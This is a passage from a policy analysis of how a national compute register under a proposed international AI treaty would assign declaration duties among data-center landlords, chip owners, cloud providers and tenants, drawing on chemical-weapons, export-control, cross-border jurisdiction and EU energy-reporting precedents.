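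A statute can easily leave out stored chips by accident. If it defined a cluster as connected or operating machines, as the American proposal did, a warehouse with a thousand boxed chips would be exempt, even though its owner could install them within weeks. The MIRI draft counts chips in the same place whether or not they are plugged in. It also treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until the treaty body certifies their destruction. A distributor or repair shop could therefore have a covered cluster in its stock.

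Many powerful chips have uses besides AI. Film studios use graphics processors to render images, and weather services run simulations on supercomputers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from others, so they would cover any chips that could be set up for AI if together they exceed the threshold. Their examples include "every supercomputer". An exemption for other uses would be hard to police, because an owner can switch from rendering films to training models by loading different software. Filing a declaration is a modest burden for a film studio, but the draft would also put its chips under monitoring.

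Gaming computers are a better candidate for an exemption. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. About 50 to 160 gaming PCs in one building could therefore exceed the threshold, and some internet cafés have that many. The regulations could exempt consumer graphics cards in ordinary desktop computers but count them once someone installs them in servers. If the exemption also covered servers, developers would have a reason to build clusters out of gaming cards.

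Finally, a fixed threshold covers more owners as chips improve. Exceeding it takes 17 H100s, but only eight B200s, four Rubin chips at 16 bits, or two at 8 bits. The MIRI draft would slow this trend by restricting research into faster chips, but the Rubin generation is already in production. Raising the threshold to keep the number of declarants steady would defeat its purpose, because two Rubin chips can do as much 8-bit training as 17 H100s. The national authority should instead expect more filings each year and let owners of small clusters use a shorter form, perhaps fields 1 to 7.

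## Choosing who must declare: landlords, cloud providers and tenants

A single declaration may require information from four companies, because the building, the chips, the cloud service and the computing job can each belong to a different one. The table shows what each company usually learns from its normal business.

| Party | Usually knows | Usually does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Colocation landlord | Who rents each room or cage, and how much power it uses | How many AI chips are inside, and which models |
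| Chip owner | Model, quantity, serial numbers and purchase records | What the chips are doing, if someone else uses them |
| Cloud provider | Which customer has which chips, and for how long | The customer's code and data |
| Cloud tenant | What it is computing | The chips' serial numbers, and sometimes their exact location |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and found that providers already record customers' names and payment details, the hardware each customer orders and the hours it is in use. Customers can fake much of the personal information, but they would find it very hard or impossible to alter the billing records. According to the paper, providers could probably use technical data they already hold to recognize a large training run and estimate how many operations it used.

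A company that runs its own chips in its own building fills all four roles, so it clearly should file. It is harder to decide who should file when the building is shared or the cluster is rented.

### The chemical rule and its "or"

American rules under the CWC make the "owner, operator, or senior management official" of a facility responsible for its filings, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information Regarding Declaration, Reporting, and Advance Notification Requirements*. The same words appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Persons responsible for submitting reports required under the APR*, the equivalent rule for nuclear reports under the Additional Protocol. The "or" causes few problems at a chemical plant, because one company usually owns and runs the site, and the reference to an official gives the government a named person to deal with.

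A shared data center is different. In an invented example, a landlord rents out a hall with 20 megawatts of power. A cloud provider keeps 8,000 H100s there, and an engineering firm keeps 24 in a locked cage, for a total of 8,024. A startup rents 2,000 of the provider's chips over the internet for three months.

If "facility" means the building, its owner is the landlord. If it means a cluster, the owner is the provider or the engineering firm, and the startup may count as an operator of the 2,000 chips that run its software. Each company could assume in good faith that another would file, leaving the hall off the register. If all four filed, the landlord would report 8,024 chips, the provider 8,000, the engineering firm 24 and the startup 2,000. The total would be 18,048 for a hall that holds 8,024, and the treaty body might ask the government to account for 10,024 chips that did not exist.

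The chemical rules solve part of the problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives each plant site a code number. *Amended declaration or report*, in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, also requires companies to keep the bureau informed of who owns and operates the site and, separately, who owns and operates each plant on it. In a compute register, the hall would be the site and each cluster a plant. The statute would still have to specify which of these four parties must file.

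The bureau can also send questions to any company that the chemical rules cover, and the company has 30 working days to answer. A compute law would need a shorter deadline, since the startup's rental would be nearly half over by then.

### When a cluster changes hands

Under the chemical rules, the buyer and seller of a declared plant must both notify the bureau before the sale takes effect or within 30 days afterward. The two also state whether the buyer will file for the whole year or each will file for its own part. A buyer that files for the whole year must hold the seller's records.

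If two successive owners split the year, both must file even if neither made enough of a chemical to trigger a declaration alone. The trigger for a Schedule 3 chemical is 30 tonnes a year, so without this rule, if each owner made 20 tonnes, neither would have to declare a plant that had made 40. The eCFR has the same provisions for facilities that handle Schedule 1 chemicals.

A compute law could also require notice from both owners, but it should not add their figures together. Chemical output accumulates over the year, so the annual total is the sum of what the two owners declare. A cluster is a stock of equipment, and if the provider sold its 8,000 chips in June, adding the two declarations would count them as 16,000. The register should close the seller's entry and open the buyer's on the same day, with the serial numbers unchanged.

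The duty to file for small parts would help track compute. Suppose the engineering firm sold one of its three eight-chip servers to the company in the next cage. It would keep 16 H100s and the buyer would have eight, so neither would be above the MIRI threshold. If the law counted unrelated owners separately, both could disappear from the register. If each party had to file once after the sale of any part of a declared cluster, the national authority would know where the chips had gone.

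A filing deadline of thirty days after the sale is too late for compute, because a new owner could complete a large training run in that time. Keeping the seller responsible until the buyer's filing arrives would be safer, and would give sellers a reason to make that filing a condition of the sale.

Numbering also needs a small change. A chemical site keeps its code number when it is sold, but the bureau issues new numbers if it goes to several owners. A data hall could keep one permanent site number, with a separate number under it for each cluster. If the provider sold 3,000 of its chips to a rival and left them in the hall, the authority would add a cluster number and keep the site number, so the landlord's records would still match.

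### Four ways to divide the work

**The landlord files for the building.** This would be the simplest arrangement for the national authority, which would get one filing for the hall and no duplicates. The landlord would not overlook a cage that it bills for power, but it cannot count the chips from outside. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts and an eight-chip B200 server about 14, so the roughly 10 megawatts that the provider's servers use could power 8,000 H100s, or B200s equivalent to about 13,000 H100s. The landlord would have to ask its customers and pass on their answers, and it would probably never hear of the startup. A court might reasonably hesitate to punish it for repeating a customer's lie.

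Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give another reason not to rely on buildings. They expect advances in distributed training, which divides one job among distant sites, to let many data centers act as one, and a landlord at one site would know nothing about the others. They recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, but expect tracking the chips to be more reliable.

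**The chip owner files.** The provider would declare 8,000 chips and the engineering firm 24, which gives the right total. Both have the invoices and serial numbers, so filing would take little work, and each would be responsible for its own figures. This option also fits Article V of the MIRI draft, which mainly requires information about hardware. But the filings would not show the startup's rental, and if an owner failed to file, no other company's filing would reveal it.

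Ownership can also be a poor basis for deciding who must declare. If a cloud provider leased its chips from a bank, the bank would have to declare equipment it had never seen. And counting by owner would miss any cluster that exceeds the threshold only when neighboring owners' servers are added together.

**The cloud provider files and passes on its customers' data.** Heim and colleagues argue for giving providers this kind of role because they are few, serve many AI developers and already keep most of the records. The provider's filing would show its 8,000 chips and the startup's use of 2,000 of them. It would omit the engineering firm, which rents space and runs its own servers. The law could cover such companies by treating them as their own providers. Heim and colleagues propose this for large technology companies, so that they cannot avoid the rules by calling their computing internal.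 The provider could fairly be punished for errors in its own records, but only the startup could be held responsible for a false description of its computing job.

Each company files what it knows, and a site number links the filings. The landlord lists its customers and the power each has contracted for. The provider and the engineering firm declare their chips, and the provider also reports the startup's rental. The startup reports its training run if the run is large enough. The authority takes its chip count only from the hardware declarations, so the other filings don't inflate the total.

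The table compares the results for the invented hall, assuming that everyone who has to file does so.

| Design | Filings | Chips counted | Startup's rental visible? | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 1 | 8,024, if customers tell the truth | No | Landlord, for facts it cannot check |
| Chip owner | 2 | 8,024 | No | Each owner |
| Cloud provider | 1 | 8,000 | Yes | Provider, and the startup for what it told the provider |
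| Layered | 5 | 8,024 | Yes | Each company, for its own filing |

The layered design costs the most to run, and the authority would need software to match the filings. It still seems the best choice for shared halls, because one party's filing can reveal that another's is missing. If the engineering firm failed to declare, for example, the landlord's list would still show a cage with no cluster number but enough power for three AI servers. The extra cost would fall mainly on large sites, since a university with 24 chips in its own basement would send in one form.

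A government with few staff could begin with hardware declarations and landlords' lists, which together would give it the count that Article V requires. It could add rental reports once the first two were working.

### What American cloud law offers

The United States has already drafted rules that could apply to rented compute. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, proposed by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of a customer or exercised substantial control over it, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used. They would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

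The proposal would need changes before it could support a treaty register. If the startup and its owners were American, the provider would not have had to verify them or report the rental. Heim and colleagues recommend extending the duties to domestic customers that use frontier-scale computing. The training reports would have included the customer's name, contact details, payment information and internet addresses, but not the number or location of the chips. The rule would probably not have covered the landlord, because it applied to companies that supply computing, storage or networks, not to those that supply space for customers' own machines.

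Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and cost them a combined $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. That averages about $11,000 per firm at the low end and $93,000 at the high end. The range is wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies resell cloud services. For the upper estimate, it assumed that all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers might do so. A government that adopted the layered design would face the same uncertainty about how many firms would have to report rentals, but much less about how many landlords would have to declare.

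AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the "know your customer" (KYC) rule as proposed and not enacted. The rule relied on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one of them, Executive Order 14110, which called for training reports and checks by foreign resellers, in January 2025. The other, which he signed on the last full day of his first term, called for the identity checks and remains in effect. A presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) extended the underlying cyber emergency in March and still listed that order among the measures taken under it. Commerce could therefore probably finish the identity checks without a new order, but it would need another basis for the training reports and reseller checks.

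Congress is considering a weaker measure, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the bill in June, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report to the Commerce Department any suspected misuse by customers associated with American adversaries, according to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026).

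The sponsors have described the bill inconsistently. In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar said it would require providers to verify their users' identities. That description better fits a separate January draft by Gottheimer, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), which would have given Commerce 180 days to issue mandatory rules.

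A register cannot depend on voluntary reports, because a provider that reports nobody breaks no law. But the June bill addresses an obstacle that a compute statute would also face. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids cloud providers to give customers' records to the government unless an exception applies or officials use the proper legal process. A later statute requiring rental reports would probably override this ban, but Congress should include an express exception so that providers do not have to guess.

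The Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote use of controlled chips under export law, passed the House in January 2026 and then needed the Senate's approval. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) advised companies to expect more customer checks and record-keeping. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. A compute law could easily repeat that mistake, so its definition should cover any company that lets another use its AI chips, whatever the parties call the service.

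### Resale and short rentals

Suppose the startup sublets 500 of its 2,000 chips to another company. The 2024 proposal treated American resellers as providers with the same duties. It made the original provider responsible for foreign resellers. The provider had to ensure that these resellers checked their own customers, pass on the resellers' reports of large training runs, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that a reseller had not corrected its failings.

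A reseller will not want to pass reports up the chain, because they would reveal its customers to a supplier it competes with. Under the layered design, the startup could instead file directly with the national authority, quoting a reference number from the provider's rental report. The filing would add a user but no chips, so the authority would not count the 500 chips twice.

Short rentals are harder to handle, because a register that providers update every 90 days might not list them until long after they end. Running at half their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the startup's 2,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 12 days. A customer that rented all 8,000 could reach it in about three days.

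A rule based on the length of the rental would therefore miss the customers that matter most. A better rule would count chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours rented, which providers already record for billing. The draft begins monitoring at 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which take about 5,600 H100-hours at the same speed. The startup would use that many in under three hours, and a customer with 16 chips in about two weeks.

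That trigger might produce more reports than an authority could read. If it were raised tenfold, to 56,000 H100-hours, the startup would still reach it on its second day, but smaller training runs would appear only in the tenants' own reports. Whatever the threshold, all providers would need to use the same identification number for each customer. Otherwise the startup could rent 1,000 chips from each of two providers, and each would see only half of its activity.

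Reports based on past bills come too late to stop a 12-day training run, so large bookings also need to be checked in advance. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could withhold computing power until the developer proves that it has notified the government. In the example, the startup would file its training report and give the provider the receipt number before getting access to the chips.

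Providers will want to rely on what customers tell them. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the cloud industry group i2Coalition, argued that a customer's certification about its AI model should satisfy the provider's reporting duty. This is reasonable for a job's purpose, which the provider cannot see directly, but not for its size, which the provider measures for billing. Providers also should not be allowed to rely on obvious falsehoods. The 2024 proposal treated deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, and a similar clause would cover a provider that ignored clear signs that a customer was training a model despite denying it.

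### Lease clauses and the default declarant

Landlords and providers can report only what their contracts let them learn and disclose. Data-center leases often run for years and promise confidentiality, and renegotiating them all before a first filing due in 90 days would be impractical. The statute should therefore insert the necessary terms into existing leases as well as new ones:

- The customer gives the landlord the cluster number for its space, or confirms in writing that it has no covered cluster there.
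- It tells the landlord before it moves AI servers in or out.
- The landlord may give the national authority the customer's name, location and power use.
- Both parties admit inspectors, and the customer opens its cage for them.
- A customer that sublets its space imposes the same terms on the new occupant.

Under these terms, the landlord does not receive serial numbers or details of the customer's work. It does not need them, and the customer may want to keep them secret. If a customer refused to cooperate, the landlord could fulfil its duty by reporting the refusal.

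Cloud contracts need fewer additions. The customer would have to identify anyone it was renting the chips for, supply a receipt before a large job, and accept that the provider could suspend its access if it did neither.

The law should also name a default declarant for the hardware, in case the contracts don't assign the duty. The best candidate is the operator, meaning the company that manages the servers on its own account and can grant or withdraw access to them. In the hypothetical hall, the provider would declare its 8,000 chips even if a bank owned them. The engineering firm would declare its 24 even if it paid a contractor to maintain them. The startup would not be the operator of the chips it rented, because the provider could cut off its access. The same rules would apply to foreign-owned companies, although enforcement might be harder.

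Companies could still have someone else prepare the filing, and a small firm might well pay its landlord to do it. But the operator should remain legally responsible, since otherwise it could sign its duty over to a shell company with no assets.

If the authority cannot identify an operator, the duty should pass to the chip owner, and then to the landlord. Suppose the engineering firm went bankrupt and abandoned its cage. The 24 chips would still be a covered cluster under the MIRI draft, even with the power off. The landlord would have to declare them if the owner's liquidator did not. Landlords would therefore have good reason to ask what a customer plans to install before renting out the space.

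## Reaching foreign-owned operators and clusters abroad

A rule requiring operators to declare their clusters doesn't settle which government they must declare them to. The operator may be a foreign company, or a domestic one whose chips are abroad. International law gives states several grounds for regulating people and companies, two of which matter most here. Territorial jurisdiction lets a state regulate whatever happens on its territory, whoever is involved, and nationality jurisdiction lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are.

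A state can make laws that apply in places where it cannot enforce them. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The United States could order an American company to declare a cluster in Malaysia and fine the company at home for refusing, but it could not send an inspector to count the chips unless Malaysia agreed.

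### Which country a company belongs to

A passport usually shows a person's nationality. For companies, legal systems use three tests. The incorporation test is based on the country under whose law the company was formed, the seat test on where its managers actually run it, and the control test on who owns or directs it.

The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). The company supplied electricity in Catalonia through subsidiaries, but it was incorporated in Toronto in 1911 and had its head office there. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who it said owned most of the company. The International Court rejected the claim because the right to protect the company belonged to Canada, where it was incorporated and had its registered office, regardless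 of its shareholders' nationality.

That judgment decides which state may bring a claim for an injured company and leaves states free to use other tests in their own laws. American export rules use a control test. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that its license requirement for advanced chips covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China and other listed countries, wherever the subsidiaries operate (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Germany long used the seat test. Its courts refused to let a Dutch company sue a builder because, in their view, the company had moved its seat to Germany when two Germans bought its shares. In *Überseering* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had to recognize the company as Dutch.

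The same disagreement would arise under a compute treaty that said only that states must make "their companies" declare. For example, a company incorporated in Singapore and managed from California would have to declare its chips to both countries if Singapore used the incorporation test and the United States the seat test, but to neither if the tests were swapped.

### Why chemical declarations stay at home

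Article VII of the CWC requires each state to apply its criminal law to prohibited acts by its nationals anywhere in the world. Declarations under Article VI, however, cover only plants on the state's territory or in other places under its jurisdiction or control. A German-owned plant in Brazil therefore appears in Brazil's declaration, not Germany's.

The criminal rule applies only to "natural persons", meaning human beings, so the convention does not oblige a state to prosecute its companies for what they do abroad. Governments were slow to adopt even this limited rule. Fifteen years after the convention took effect, 116 members, or 62 percent, had extended their criminal law in this way, according to the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012). National laws can also apply abroad for some purposes but not for reporting. Botswana's *Chemical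 Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (2018) has a section on extraterritorial jurisdiction, but its duty to notify officials of a suspected weapon covers only things found in Botswana.

The split makes sense for chemicals. Plants are declared by location because the host state can enter them, and each plant then appears in only one national declaration. The ban has to follow people abroad because they could otherwise escape it by crossing a border.

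Both reasons apply to compute, but remote use makes them harder to separate. A researcher in Osaka can run a prohibited training job on chips in Malaysia. Japan would hardly need nationality jurisdiction to punish her, since she typed the commands on Japanese territory. Her employer is a harder case. Companies direct almost all large training runs, so a compute treaty that copied the words "natural persons" would leave out the parties best able to break it. The treaty should extend the training ban to companies and leave hardware declarations to the host state.

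The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues does not settle how far a state's jurisdiction extends. Article I requires states to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction extends beyond borders. Article V, on declaring clusters, mentions only jurisdiction. An American official could reasonably read it as covering the overseas subsidiaries of American companies, and a Malaysian official could reasonably read it as covering everything in Malaysia.

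### One cluster, four countries

Suppose an American cloud company owns a subsidiary incorporated in Singapore. The subsidiary owns and operates 1,000 H100s in a data center in Johor, Malaysia, and a Japanese drug company rents all of them over the internet. The table shows how many chips would appear in the treaty body's total under four possible rules, depending on which states had joined.

| Rule | Who files | All four join | Malaysia stays out | Singapore stays out | United States stays out |
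|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | Subsidiary, in Malaysia | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nationality, by incorporation | Subsidiary, in Singapore | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Control | Parent, in the United States | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Combined | All of the above | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Each rule on its own counts the cluster correctly unless one particular country stays out of the treaty, in which case the rule misses the cluster entirely. The combined rule always includes the cluster but counts it at least twice.

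The advantage of the territorial rule is that the company can change the result only by moving the chips. Under the nationality rule, the subsidiary could take the servers off the register without moving them by selling them to a shell company in a non-member state. The control rule is harder to escape this way because the shell would still have an owner, but the law would have to define control. If two companies each owned half of the subsidiary and control meant owning more than half, neither would have to file. If the threshold were 25 percent, which the American cloud proposal of 2024 used to identify customers' owners, both would have to file, and the treaty body would count 2,000 chips.

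A territorial rule can also fail even if every state has joined the treaty, because a company can keep its chips below the threshold in each country. Only the parent company or its government could see the total.

Japan does not appear in the table because its drug company operates no chips. If the company had to declare the chips it used, the total would rise by 1,000 in every case where Japan was a treaty member. The company should instead report its training run and the rental. The training report would naturally go to the Japanese authority, which can question the people who wrote the code. Malaysia would need a copy to match the run to the hardware.

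### Duties on the parent

A government that wants to know about clusters abroad can require a company at home to report them. The American reporting rule proposed in 2024 would have covered the foreign branches of American organizations. It would not have covered a subsidiary in Singapore, because a subsidiary, unlike a branch, is a separate company. Congress has gone further in sanctions law. Since 2012, an American parent has faced civil penalties if a foreign subsidiary it owns or controls does business with Iran that would be illegal for the parent.

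Congress would have to state explicitly that a compute statute applies abroad, because American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an American who had worked in Saudi Arabia for an American company could not sue it for discrimination there, since the civil rights law did not clearly cover work abroad. Later that year, Congress amended the law to protect American citizens working for foreign companies that an American employer controls, and to excuse an employer where compliance would break the law of the country where the workplace was. A compute statute could copy both clauses, but the second would let a host state hide a cluster simply by making it illegal to declare it.

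A parent company also has to be able to get the information. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, after a federal appeals court sided with Microsoft's refusal to hand over emails it stored in Dublin. The act offers a test for access, because it requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they keep it. Under this test, an American cloud company would have to supply its subsidiary's serial numbers, since it can presumably look them up in the group's asset records. American courts disagree about what control means, though. Some ask whether the company has a legal right to the records, and others ask whether it could get them in practice. The two approaches could easily lead to different results for a parent that owns 40 percent of a joint venture.

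The test works better for records than for chips. South Africa applies a similar test to the goods themselves. Tanzman and Kellman report that its chemical rules require anyone who controls an activity involving controlled goods, or has possession or custody of the goods, to register. In Johor, that wording could cover the landlord as well as the subsidiary, and perhaps the Japanese tenant. It would help a government find everyone who knew about the cluster, but it would not identify which one of them must declare it.

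### Conditions on exported chips

The United States can also regulate the chips, because its export law still applies after they leave the country. A foreign buyer may need permission from the US government to resell them or use them for a new purpose.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended this control to rented computing. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since November 19, narrows that exemption. It requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows that a data center anywhere in the world will use them to supply a significant volume of computing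 to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries.

A significant volume means a total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100s, or 47 times the MIRI threshold. The rule adds up the performance of data centers that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a large rental between two linked sites. It also covers later changes of use, so a data center that bought its chips for local customers would need a license if it then took on a large Chinese one, even if it had not been a party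 to the original export. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent need no such license if the transactions are reported. Morrison Foerster notes that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips files the reports, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly.

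The Johor cluster would qualify for the exemption because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is American. If a Chinese company replaced the Japanese tenant and rented all 1,000 chips, the total would be 15.8 million and the license requirement would apply. If it rented only 700 chips, the total would be 11.1 million and the requirement would not apply. But 700 H100s running at half their top speed could still reach the MIRI draft's training limit in a little over a month.

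BIS will learn a good deal from these reports and license applications, but they will not give it a register. The reports record shipments, so they will omit chips that were in place before November 19 and stay there. They also omit chips not subject to American export law, which may include a growing share of Chinese chips. And the exemption depends on the owner's nationality, whereas a treaty register must cover American-owned clusters as fully as any others.

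The more useful precedent is to give companies chips in return for information and promises. In 2024 BIS created a program that let approved foreign data centers receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country also had to assure the U.S. government that the technology would be safe and secure. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, exporters of certain chips to China must certify the recipient's security procedures.

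States that export chips under a treaty could require the buyer to declare its cluster to the host country's national authority before switching it on, and to bind any later buyer to the same duty. If the host country had not joined the treaty, the buyer could file with the exporting state. Scher and colleagues already plan for export controls on chips bound for countries outside their agreement, so a reporting condition would give companies in those countries a lawful way to buy. The condition could also take effect quickly. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the November rule without prior notice and comment.

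Export conditions are strongest before delivery. Once a buyer has its chips, the exporter can threaten only to withhold the next shipment, which matters little to a company that plans to use its current chips for three years. BIS has also threatened host countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule with import restrictions or a lower standing in the American export system. Singapore's first response was cautious; AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported a joint statement by two ministries that the government was studying the details. A treaty body that relied on such threats would in practice depend on Washington, and China would be unlikely to accept its figures.

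### When two countries' laws conflict

A blocking statute forbids people to obey certain foreign laws or to give certain information to foreign authorities. A French law of 1968, strengthened in 1980, prohibits sending economic or technical information as evidence for foreign court or administrative proceedings. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. An American parent company with a cluster in Shanghai could be fined in the United States for leaving the cluster out of a declaration and penalized in China for giving the details to American investigators.

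American courts do not treat such laws as a complete excuse for withholding evidence. In the *Aérospatiale* case (1987), two French aircraft manufacturers argued that the 1968 law prevented them from giving evidence to American plaintiffs. The Supreme Court held that the law did not take away an American court's power to order them to do so. In deciding whether to issue such an order, judges should consider comity, the respect that one country's courts show for another's laws and interests. The factors include how important the information is, where it originated and whether there is another way to get it.

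The last factor favors a treaty. If Malaysia already reports the Johor cluster to the treaty body, an American court has less reason to force the parent to break Malaysian law for the same figures. The French statute also makes an exception for international agreements, so it could permit a filing that a treaty requires but not one that the United States demands on its own. The compute treaty should also require each member to exempt declarations from its secrecy and blocking laws. It cannot secure that exemption from states that stay out, and the parent's information would be most valuable for clusters in those states.

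Investment treaties add a different risk for the host country, because many let foreign investors take a government to arbitration for seizing their property or treating them unfairly. The American parent cannot rely on an investment treaty with Malaysia, but its Singaporean subsidiary might use the investment agreement of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which defines companies by where they are incorporated. The subsidiary could therefore count as Singaporean in an arbitration claim even if it counts as American for an export license. Malaysia could refuse it the agreement's protection if owners from outside the member states controlled it and it had no substantial business in Singapore.

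A foreign owner's claim against a simple duty to declare would probably fail, since the owner keeps its chips and its business. A claim would be more likely to succeed if Malaysia required declarations only from foreign operators, leaked a cluster's design to a local competitor, or ordered the chips to another site without compensation. The statute should apply the same duties to local and foreign companies, and the treaty should state that it prevails over investment agreements between its members.

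### Counting the cluster once

A tie-break rule could keep the combined rule's coverage without its double-counting. Every chip would count in the total of the first State Party on this list:

1. the state where the chips are;
2. the state where the operator is incorporated;
3. the state where the operator's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

Chips on a ship or satellite would count as located in the state that registered it. Other states could still require filings from their own companies. They would send these filings to the treaty body as cross-checks, under the host state's cluster number, and leave them out of their own totals.

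Under the rule, the total for the Johor cluster is 1,000 chips in every column of the table. Malaysia reports the chips if it has joined, Singapore reports them if it has joined and Malaysia has not, and the United States reports them if neither has. If Malaysia joins later, Singapore closes its entry on the day Malaysia opens one. The parent's list would also reveal small groups of chips that no host had to count.

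The rule is weak because it assigns a cluster to a state that may be unable to check it. If Malaysia stayed out of the treaty, Singapore could demand invoices and serial numbers from the subsidiary, but nobody could enter the hall in Johor without Malaysia's consent. If Malaysia joined, its figure would take priority even if its authority was understaffed or preferred not to look closely. A conflicting American filing would give the treaty body grounds to ask questions, but not the power to replace Malaysia's figure.

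The rule also fails if the site, the operator and the parent are all outside the treaty. A Japanese company could then rent a large undeclared cluster, and only Japan could act. The CWC bars members from making or using Schedule 1 chemicals outside the territories of member states, and in 2012 the OPCW counted 102 members that had fully applied this ban to people and companies. A compute treaty could likewise forbid members' companies to operate or rent covered clusters in non-member states. That would remove most of the need for the second and third steps of the list, but cloud providers would lose every data center they had in a country that refused to join. They would lobby hard for a long transition, during which the treaty body would rely on figures that no inspector could check.

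## Building on data-center energy reporting

A national authority could use data-center energy reporting to start its register. Operators of large data centers in the European Union report each site's owner, location, size and power use every year, and the United States is planning a similar survey. Governments designed these schemes to plan power grids and save energy, and none requires operators to report how many AI chips a site contains. The data could still save the authority months of identifying which companies to contact.

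### The EU database

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires member states to make data-center owners and operators publish basic facts about their sites, except for trade secrets. It exempts sites that serve only defense and civil protection. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the detailed rules and establishes a European database for data centers with an installed information technology (IT) power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Installed IT power demand is the sum of the rated power of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms, so it excludes cooling and does not depend on how heavily the equipment is used.

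The first reports were due in September 2024. Since 2025, reports covering the previous calendar year have been due each May 15. Operators file through a national scheme if their country has one, and otherwise directly with the European database. Each site needs its own report, as does each data center on a shared campus.

| Subject | What the operator reports |
|---|---|
| Identity | Site name; names and contact details of the owner and operator |
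| Location | Code of the municipality |
| Type | Kind of data center, month of opening, backup power and cooling |
| Size | Installed IT power and floor area |
| Energy and water | Total energy, energy used by IT equipment, renewable energy, water, reused heat |
| Computing capacity | Benchmark score of the servers; storage in petabytes |
| Data traffic | Bandwidth and volume in and out of the computer rooms |

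The benchmark score would not help much in measuring the compute of AI chips. It comes from a test called SERT, which mainly exercises a server's general-purpose processor (CPU), memory and storage. Operators may look the score up by the CPU's part number. A server with eight H100s could therefore score about the same as one with the same CPU and no AI chips.

The regulation also allows gaps that a treaty register could not. Operators must report the score only for servers installed since the rules took effect in mid-2024. In the first round, they could omit many of the energy and water figures if they explained why. Landlords may calculate the score from 90 percent of their new servers, measured by power, and extrapolate the rest. That is reasonable for statistics, but in a hall with 10 megawatts of new servers, the omitted tenth could include nearly 800 H100s.

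The regulation makes the operator of a shared building file the report, and it distinguishes three kinds of operator. An enterprise operator runs a data center for its own company. A colocation operator is a landlord whose customers install their own servers. A "co-hosting" operator also supplies the servers, so it is the closest of the three to a cloud provider.

A cloud provider that rents space in a data hall counts as a colocation customer and does not file a report for that hall. The landlord files one report for the whole hall without naming its customers, and may collect their figures through what the regulation calls "an anonymous internal reporting mechanism". This anonymity protects the customers, but a compute register would need their names.

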